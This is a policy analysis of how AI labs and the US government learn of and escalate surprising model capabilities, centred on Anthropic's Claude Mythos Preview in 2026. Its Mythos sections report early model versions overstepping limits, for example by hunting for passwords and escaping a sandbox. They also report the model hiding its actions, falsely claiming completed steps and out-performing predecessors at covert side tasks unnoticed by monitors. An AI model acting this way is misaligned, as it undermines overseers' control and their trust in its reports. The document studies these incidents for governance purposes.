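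The board follows this through its Safety and Security Committee, which can demand information from executives and ask OpenAI to delay a release. The board can also reverse the executives' decisions. These powers are stronger than a right to receive copies. But the framework sets no deadline for telling the committee that a model has crossed a threshold, and directors can't demand a report on a result they haven't heard of, a difficulty OpenAI's outside directors also had in 2022.

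For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing at release what it tested, what it found and why it decided to go ahead, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and of the advisory group's recommendation. The framework does not require OpenAI to tell a government at any point.

If a capability is rated Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule became important in 2026, when OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating. By then OpenAI was revising the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Constantin also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs.

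According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, but the dispute shows how much a framework depends on staffing, because the advisory group can only judge a Capabilities Report if someone has had time to test the model properly and write one.

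In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from a secure site at the company. The arrangements include discussions with employees, a process for disputes and a period for responsible disclosure before publication. If the pilot works, an independent assessor could know about a finding while the advisory group is still considering it.

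### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind tries to raise the alarm before a model reaches a dangerous level. Its framework defines Critical Capability Levels for AI research, misalignment and several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation to the kinds of misuse. Each early-warning test has an "alert threshold" below the critical level, meant to flag a model that might reach that level before the next round of tests. The company intends to test its strongest models regularly, and to test any that might show an exceptional jump over earlier ones.

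Under Google DeepMind's framework, if a model passes an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts as needed, and prepare a response plan. "Appropriate" company bodies must approve the plan. The framework leaves the choice of bodies open but gives examples, such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council. All the named bodies are part of the company's management. The directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, have no defined role in the process.

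Unlike the other two frameworks, Google DeepMind's describes when the company would approach a government. The company says only that it "aims" to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The condition is narrow and would not apply if Google believed its safeguards had dealt with the danger, however much the ability had surprised its researchers. Officials might want to know anyway, since another lab could soon build a model with the same ability and weaker safeguards.

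| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Internal experts (duty) | Staff run automated tests (duty) and may add expert deep dives (discretion) | Staff run early-warning tests (intention as to how often) |
| Who writes it up | The same experts, in a Risk Report (duty) | Staff, in a Capabilities Report (duty) | Staff, in a response plan after an alert (duty) |
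| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (duty) | Chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice (duty) | Company councils approve the plan (duty; choice of council is discretionary) |
| When directors hear | Promptly after approval of a Risk Report; the Trust also gets regular briefings (duty) | No deadline; the Safety and Security Committee can demand information (discretion) | No defined step |
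| When a government hears | No general step; policy recommendations on some weapons threats (intention) | No defined step | After a critical level with unmitigated, material public risk (intention) |
| When the public hears | Every three to six months, with off-cycle analyses for some models (duty) | With major releases (duty, with redactions) | No fixed deadline in the framework |

### Other labs

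Microsoft's framework of February 2025 tracks model capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Test results go to the executives who run its AI governance programme, or to their delegates, with a recommendation on deployment. Under its own framework from the same month, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe through cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Meta would hold back release of a model at its "high" risk level and stop development at "critical". Because of the word "uniquely", a dangerous ability may not count if people can already get it elsewhere.

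xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline for a finished version in May, and released one in August. Some of its thresholds are plain numbers. For example, a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Numbers like this are easy to check and may miss whatever the test leaves out. xAI did promise to notify law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event, including loss of control of a model.

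Outsiders know less about escalation inside Chinese labs. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a detailed framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that a model must not cross. Chinese researchers have therefore worked on the same problem, but a framework from a state-backed laboratory doesn't show who at DeepSeek would hear about a surprising result, or whether that person could stop a release.

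### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A lapse at Google gives some idea of how labs treat their promises when a launch is at stake. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model. It did not publish a model card (its name for a system card) until 16 April, 22 days later. Outside experts complained that the six-page card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework.

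Google replied that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. She said experimental releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way and improve it with users' feedback. But Google had offered the model to all users of its free Gemini app within days of the launch.

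In an open letter in August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise it made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Google told TIME that it was meeting its public commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined the model. Google also confirmed that it gave the institute access only after the model's release in March.

Google probably did not break the text of its framework, which set no date for publication. The stronger complaint is that the delay broke its wider promises, including one to the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, though Google could argue that those promises did not cover an experimental release. Google later disclosed in its technical report on Gemini 2.5 that the Pro model had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level, and that it had responded by testing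 more often. The early-warning system had worked inside Google, but the public had been using versions of the model without this information.

### Findings that no rule catches

The same discovery can trigger a formal process at one lab and none at another. A model that finds unknown flaws in well-protected software would go to OpenAI's advisory group, and it could set off an alert at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic tests for this ability and reports the results in system cards, so it would be unlikely to miss it, but the ability alone would not require the company to publish an off-cycle analysis. thezvi thought it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core list. None of the three frameworks covers pure mathematics, although a large advance there could help someone break a code.

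The timing of tests creates another gap. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). It then lengthened the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. The argument about quality is fair, but a surprising capability that appears in the second month may then wait longer for a thorough assessment. Amodei's proposed legislation would instead require a lab to complete an assessment whenever it began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally.

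Monitoring between tests is supposed to fill the gap but sometimes fails. thezvi points out that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. If a lab can miss a break-in by its own model, it can presumably also miss a new skill that causes no damage.

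The frameworks mostly begin with a formal test, but people often discover capabilities in other ways. An engineer who sees a model do something remarkable has clear instructions only if it happens during an evaluation. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but an unexpected capability is not a breach. Senior staff may not hear about the discovery that week unless the engineer thinks to mention it.

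## Claude Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

In early 2026, leading researchers at Anthropic learned that a new model was unusually strong before most of their colleagues could use it. Results during the training of Claude Mythos Preview pointed to what Anthropic called "very strong general capabilities" in the system card, and the company was worried enough to test the model for a day before deploying it internally. Six weeks later, on 7 April, it announced it would not release the model to the public. Instead, about 50 organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in important software through a programme called Project Glasswing.

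Other people learned about the model in between, some from Anthropic and some from a leak. Several of the dates are not public.

| Date | Event | Who newly knew |
|---|---|---|
| Not public | Training results suggest a very strong model | Researchers following the training, then research leaders |
| By 24 February | Anthropic holds a 24-hour review | The review team and a small group of testers |
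| 24 February | Internal use begins | Anthropic's staff more widely |
| Not public, but several weeks before 7 April | Pilot use outside the company begins | A few customers, including future Glasswing partners |
| Not public, but by 7 April | Anthropic briefs US officials | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Commerce Department and others |
| Late March | Fortune reports a leak | Rival labs, possible attackers and the public |
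| 7 April | Announcement and system card | The public, in detail; some 40 more organisations get the model |

It is also unclear when Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust first heard, because the policy at the time did not require the company to tell them when a model surprised its researchers.

### The ability to attack software

Anthropic first worried that such a strong model might damage the company's own systems. Testing showed that Mythos Preview could find zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers, and could write working attacks that used them. The system card does not give a date for this finding, which later kept the model off the market.

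In one comparison, Anthropic tested its models on version 147 of the Firefox browser. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and asked it to take control of a simplified copy of the browser that lacked some of the usual defences. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably and could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

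People without security expertise could notice this ability. Goldstein recounts in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find ways into a system overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning.

Outside testers also saw an early version, which was the first model to finish one of their private "cyber ranges" (simulated networks that an attacker has to work through step by step). It also completed an attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. But it failed on a range that simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Government organisations were among those that tested the model before the announcement, but Anthropic did not name them.

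Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company first tried the model internally and with a very small outside group. He called the feedback "overwhelmingly clear" in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, and Anthropic then decided on the restricted launch. He added that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

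Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. This alarmed thezvi, whose *Claude Mythos* calls the policy's omission of cyberattacks "kind of wild" because Anthropic already knew about the model when it issued the policy. The criticism is strongest if Anthropic knew about the hacking ability by 24 February, when the policy took effect, but it may then have known only that the model was very capable in general. Even so, earlier models had been getting better at finding flaws, so the company had reason to expect further improvement.

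### The 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new model version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time it kept the first usable version out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, where a model writes programs, runs commands and can work for long periods with little supervision. Only a small testing group had access at first.

During the 24 hours, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. An automated auditor put the model through simulated situations, and the team repeated the audit while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Other checks tested how well the model could evade safeguards, how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning, and whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous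 abilities. The team also replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's coding agents and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team combined the results into one recommendation, and "research leadership" reviewed it before lifting the block. Anthropic did not name these leaders or mention any role for the board or the Responsible Scaling Officer in its account. The decision therefore seems to have rested with people who were also responsible for the research the model would speed up.

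The model passed, and the team found no sign that it was pursuing hidden goals of its own. It also refused to help steal weights or keys. The warning signs were that it was better than its predecessor at carrying out a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes falsely claimed to have completed steps or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs.

Outsiders gave the review less attention than the model's hacking, and IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* called it an important, overlooked detail. thezvi thought the decision to start internal use was potentially the most important of all, because a badly misaligned model could do fatal damage inside the lab without ever being released. A day of tests is a small precaution against that danger, but it gave a few people a chance to object, which they had not had with earlier models.

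### What staff discovered afterwards

The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which Anthropic said emerged only when staff were using the model under monitoring. It reported "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal deployment, nearly all involving early versions. Typically, the model got round a restriction to finish a task, for example by looking for passwords it had not been given. In rare cases it then hid what it had done. Anthropic admitted that when it first deployed these versions, it did not know how much risk they posed.

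The researcher whose test included the sandbox escape learned that it had worked when the model unexpectedly emailed them while they were eating a sandwich in a park. Another researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it also stopped everyone else's similar evaluations. Software that screened records of the model's work afterward found less visible conduct. Clear cover-ups by the early versions appeared in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, so a person reading a sample would almost certainly have missed them.

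The review also failed partly because attempts to get round restrictions were rare. The monitoring software found them in less than 0.01% of the model's responses. Even at 0.01%, a test of 1,000 responses would contain no such attempt about 90% of the time, since 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90. Anthropic also attributed the failure to its automated auditor, which struggled to imitate very long working sessions, and to the 24-hour limit, which encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. Restricting access to a few people made the test safer but exposed the model to fewer of the situations it would soon face.

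Some researchers had seen a related problem during training. The model tried to get around limits on its internet access in about 0.05% of training episodes, usually to find a shortcut to an answer, and succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. When Anthropic allowed internal use, it knew of loosely similar behaviour but could not tell what that behaviour would lead to in real work.

After the incidents, Anthropic changed the model's training several times and added tests for reckless actions. It also added filters after the model put confidential material on publicly accessible web pages. Anthropic had shared some early versions with outside pilot users, who reported no serious incidents of this kind. In the system card, it urged its partners not to use even the final model where a reckless action could do lasting harm. Whether pilot users got a similar warning earlier is not public.

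Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, objected to the retraining. He argued that the incidents were warning signs of a deeper problem, and that Anthropic had trained the model until the signs disappeared without finding out what caused them. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who worked on the system card, disagreed that the improvement was meaningless. But he said, in an exchange that thezvi reproduces, that he had wanted readers to worry even more about the industry's safety processes than about the model's conduct. Few companies publish this much about their own mistakes, but outsiders read about the incidents only after Anthropic had dealt with most of them, too late to influence the response.

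Anthropic promised to repeat the review for future models, with practice runs beforehand and more tests inside the tools its staff use. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the process.

### The Risk Report of 24 February

On the day internal use began, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and its first Risk Report. The most capable model the report covered was Claude Opus 4.6. After the April announcement, readers on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, noticed that the dates matched and asked whether the report should have covered Mythos Preview.

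The new policy required a Risk Report to cover all publicly deployed models and any internal model that Anthropic determined could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". A footnote limited these risks to the policy's categories, which were chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by an AI system, and automated research.

The first reason to include the model is the review. Anthropic had just delayed internal use for the first time because it feared what the model might do, and the policy's sabotage category was largely about models with wide access inside AI companies. By August, Anthropic was covering models of this sort, including Model 2, which thezvi noted was a smaller jump in ability than Mythos Preview had been over Opus 4.6.

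The case against depends on the word "determine". The review had found nothing alarming enough to stop internal use, so Anthropic could say that on 24 February it had not concluded that the model posed significant extra risks. The model's hacking ability fell outside the policy's categories. If the report came out in the morning and staff got the model in the afternoon, there was also no internal deployment to cover. If Anthropic had wanted to use scheduling to keep the model out of the report, it could have given staff the model a day later and avoided the question.

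Anthropic probably kept to the wording, but the omission defeated much of the report's purpose. The report was supposed to tell the public about the risks of the company's models, and its assessment was out of date within hours. Research leaders knew that a much stronger model was ready for use, and readers had no way to find out.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* raises two further questions about timing. The first is whether Anthropic met the 30-day deadline for discussing a riskier internal model, which ran from when Anthropic itself concluded that the model was riskier. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, so it complied only if it reached that conclusion on or after 8 March or never reached it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, rated the risk from misalignment very low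 but higher than before, which could support either reading. The post's author considered a breach of this rule uncertain.

The author was more confident about the second question. The policy also required a discussion when Anthropic "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model. By 7 April, many Glasswing partners, including companies whose software runs much of the internet, had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. The author saw no principled reason why giving the model to about 40 more organisations should count as public deployment if giving it to those partners did not.

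The policy did not define public deployment, so outsiders cannot settle whether a confidential trial with a few companies counted as one. Anthropic could reasonably argue that such a trial is not public in any ordinary sense. But by that standard the wider restricted release was hardly public either, and Anthropic wrote in the system card that the policy required it to publish a discussion at the "release" of a model like this.

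Anthropic has since changed the wording. Under the July 2026 version, a Risk Report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so it can omit a model that staff first use on publication day. Anthropic said this would let it produce more thorough reports without adding recent developments at short notice, and it did not mention the dispute in its log of changes. The policy still doesn't define public deployment.

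### The leak and the briefings

The public first heard about the model in late March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had mistakenly left a draft announcement in files anyone could find online. The draft named the model and warned about its cyber abilities, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small number of customers. According to Goldstein, a separate accident on 31 March put 512,000 lines of the company's code on the internet.

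Rivals and criminals learned from the leak that such a model existed while most of the flaws it had found were still open. Even on 7 April, about 99% of the flaws had no fix. Security teams that were not on Anthropic's list also learned of the model, but with too little detail to do much beyond their usual precautions. Anthropic had evidently been preparing an announcement, so the leak affected the order in which people heard more than what they eventually learned.

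By 7 April, Anthropic had been briefing the Commerce Department, CISA (which helps protect America's civilian networks) and what a company official called "a broader array of actors". The official would not tell Axios whether the Pentagon was among them. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a "supply chain risk" in March. President Trump had also ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

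Some agencies tested the model anyway, including CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. CISA had a briefing but, according to press reports later in April, still had no access to the model. An agency in that position could warn others about the capability but could not use the model to look for weaknesses in the networks it protects.

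UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and judged its cyber abilities a "step up" from those of other leading models. It may well have had the model before the announcement, because Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described a decision that September as the first to exclude the institute from pre-release tests of Anthropic's models. Other foreign governments had much less access. European allies asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security.

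Banks received their warning from the government. In the week of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several large American banks to a meeting about the risks from Mythos, Bloomberg reported. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the Glasswing partners that Anthropic had named. The meeting showed the other banks how seriously officials took the threat, but it did not give them access to the model.

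### Who got to use the model first

Project Glasswing began with 11 named partners besides Anthropic. Four were the large technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco make chips or network equipment, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. The other two were the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and the bank JPMorgan Chase. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose volunteers often maintain code that large companies depend on. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on how security practices should change.

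The argument for telling these organisations first is strong in cybersecurity, because the same skill that helps an attacker find a flaw helps the software's maker fix it. When Microsoft or Apple repairs its software, hundreds of millions of people benefit without using the model themselves. Publishing the flaws, or releasing the model to everyone, would have helped attackers before most of the flaws were fixed.

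The partners had little time, because Graham expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months, and Axios reported that OpenAI was already finalising one for its own restricted group. Later that year, Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) counted more than 33,000 serious flaws that defenders had found using Claude. That supports giving defenders a head start, although the figure covers more than this programme, and a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Installation alone can take weeks or months.

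Critics mostly accepted the need for a restricted release but objected to who controlled it. Goldstein called Glasswing responsible and necessary, but expected it to reach only a tiny percentage of the world's vulnerable infrastructure at first. Power plants and water systems often run old software that their operators can't easily update. Just Security raised concerns about schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford good defences, and suggested that many organisations might move to services run by the few companies with early access. The programme could then make everyone safer while also giving those companies more power.

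Anthropic also had its own interests in the choice. Amazon and Google, which were on the list, were major investors in the company, while OpenAI, its closest rival, was not on the list. There were good security reasons to include Amazon and Google, since both make essential software, and OpenAI had a comparable model on the way. But no outside body with a duty to the public had to approve the list, so it is hard to check how much each reason counted.

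The objection is stronger for some of those left out than for others. A small hospital would gain little from a model that finds flaws in software, because other people write the software it uses. It needs working fixes and someone to install them. But a foreign government or a large bank has its own software and specialists who could have used the model immediately. Anthropic could have added more such organisations sooner, though each one would have increased the risk of theft or misuse. At least one group did get unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

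Giving the government a say would not necessarily have given more organisations access, since the Trump administration reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to add another 70. The White House was also considering an executive order on vetting new models before release, and issued one in June. That month Anthropic widely released a version of Mythos that was blocked from cybersecurity tasks, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The public could then use much of what Anthropic's staff had been using since February, but not the cybersecurity capabilities that had led the company to hold the model back.

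## Government access to models before release

American officials first made agreements to test unreleased models nearly two years before the June 2026 order, and British officials had sought access even earlier. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the country early or priority access to their models for safety research. The next month seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their systems before release and let outsiders test them. Governments and companies endorsed pre-release testing at Britain's AI safety summit that November. None of these promises was legally binding, and the companies still decided which models to show, how early, and to whom.

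### What CAISI can test

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. The institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two labs.

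On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI signed national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* attributes these agreements to pressure after Mythos. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

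By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. A few officials therefore knew about models unknown to the public. But the agreements also cover testing after release, so some of the evaluations may have been of models that were already public.

Labs frequently give CAISI versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards removed. The released version may refuse to write a cyberattack, and a tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model could write one. Tests without safeguards come closer to showing what a thief could do with stolen weights, but they reveal much less about how well the safeguards would hold up against determined users.

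The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. These evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. Other agencies can therefore learn of a finding through CAISI without the lab contacting each one.

NIST did not name the models it had tested or give any results in its announcement. It also did not say how long testers usually have or how soon a lab must offer a new model, so "before release" could mean anything from an afternoon to six months before. Neither announcement describes a duty to notify CAISI when a model surprises its developers.

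### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to the agency that approves new medicines, calling them an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but the signed order was much weaker.

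The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, consulting other offices, develop a classified way to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model meets that threshold, even while the model is still under development.
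3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting officials who include the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
5. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

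Participation is voluntary for developers. The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises a compulsory licence or government clearance for new models.

The order's text counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports usually described them as a period before public release. The release to partners may come much earlier. Anthropic's pilot customers, for example, had Mythos Preview several weeks before the company announced it. If the order had applied then, officials could have expected to see the model before those customers did. But 30 days is a maximum, so a lab that gave the government two days would still fit the order's description.

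The order also gave the main decision to the NSA and only a consulting role to NIST, even though NIST's CAISI had the agreements and the experience. The NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than a standards agency does, and most of what it knows is secret. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so being alarmingly good at biology would not make a model a covered model.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

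Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order, before agencies had written the framework. Fable 5 had safeguards that limited its use for some cybersecurity tasks, and Mythos 5 was the company's strongest cybersecurity model. Three days after the launch, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

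The letter applied to foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers that night, and many of them presumably learned of the government's concern when the service stopped. Some of the employees best placed to investigate the problem may also have lost access.

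This did not contradict the order's promise about licensing, at least in law, because the promise limited what agencies could do under the order's own provisions on new models. Another clause preserved the powers they already had. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* gave the most likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department had often sent such letters to companies that export chips to China, but never one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension to AI models unprecedented.

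The government and Anthropic explained the letter differently. Reuters obtained a copy, and *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic said the government was worried about a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that could let people use Fable 5 to find software flaws. Both explanations may be right, since a foreign intelligence service could use a jailbreak to misuse the model.

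Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and said other companies' models had similar weaknesses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reproduces the company's statement, which suggested there had been a "misunderstanding". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in law.

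It is unclear how much officials had seen before the launch. A testing agreement with Anthropic had been in place since 2024, and CAISI had tested Mythos Preview, so some officials already knew what this family of models could do. They may have tested Fable 5 or Mythos 5 as well. But even a good test of the models' abilities might not have prevented the dispute, because the alleged problem was in Fable 5's safeguards. If CAISI had tested a version without safeguards, it could have learned how dangerous the model might be, but not how easily a customer could get past the safeguards.

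Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and the Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so at the administration's request and said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

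Other labs could draw opposite lessons from what happened in June. The investor David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". If candour brings closer scrutiny, labs have a reason to say less. But a lab that lets officials examine a model early may avoid having to switch it off three days after launch.

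### How the framework took effect

In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the AI clearinghouse that the June order had called for, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Such a clearinghouse can tell a software maker what to repair without telling anyone which unreleased model found the flaw or what else that model can do.

That month, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The article adds that labs had previously made this choice themselves, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar group called Daybreak. A White House official replied that the government did not approve releases. Officials can choose a model's first users without formally approving its release,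 but the effect on a lab waiting to sell the model may be similar.

The White House said it completed its AI framework by the deadline of 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that officials went through the framework on 4 August with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Officials did not plan to publish the document, so companies without an invitation had to guess what it contained. People in the industry told Semafor that some of these companies might stay out of the reviews for that reason.

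Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework, citing several people who had heard about the briefings. The framework covers "closed" models, which a company keeps on its own computers or offers as a service, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the models must stay in high-security environments with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses them.

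These precautions address the fear that government testing could lead to a leak. But excluding open models leaves a gap, because an early warning would be especially useful for models that nobody can recall after people have downloaded them.

In early August, officials were still working out which measures to use, how to disclose results and when to begin the tests, according to The Next Web. The head of the American testing body had also resigned after three months. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA had taken a key role in the programme, although the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

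The best public evidence that the system was operating comes from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the programme on 7 August, and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It had to list them, however, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

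| Records | Date in 2026 | The government's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 draft, 7 pages | 24 May | An executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority |
| 1 document, 7 pages | 31 July | The voluntary framework for covered models |
| 28 emails and letters, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | Messages telling labs which trusted partners could have a covered model before release |

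The earliest message dates from the day before the June announcements about GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, so officials were clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. The government also said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. This suggests that labs propose customers and officials decide which of them get access first. The list does not show when officials first saw each model.

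The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and would reveal confidential business information. It has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since a lab that knew the exact tests could train its model to score just below the threshold, and an enemy could learn what American agencies worry about. The case for hiding how the process works seems weaker, because an engineer who discovers something alarming can't use an unpublished framework to check whether their employer should have offered the model for review.

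Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous safety testing but objects that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or outside experts, who may release and use models. The organisation, which is a party to the case, also argues that the administration has used regulation to favour some companies over others. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes a related complaint in Semafor, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

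### Models that are far from release

At the August briefing, officials encouraged companies to share models that were as close to public release as possible rather than early versions, people familiar with the discussions told Axios. This may be the framework's most important limit as a way for the government to learn about surprising capabilities when they first appear.

Suppose researchers discover on 1 March that a partly trained model can break into well-defended networks. Staff begin using the model on 1 April, and the lab plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 July. If the lab gives the government access the full 30 days before the partner release, that access begins on 1 June, three months after the discovery and two months after internal use began. If the lab then decides the model is too dangerous and postpones the partner release until September, the government's access can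 move back too, so officials could wait longer because the lab was cautious.

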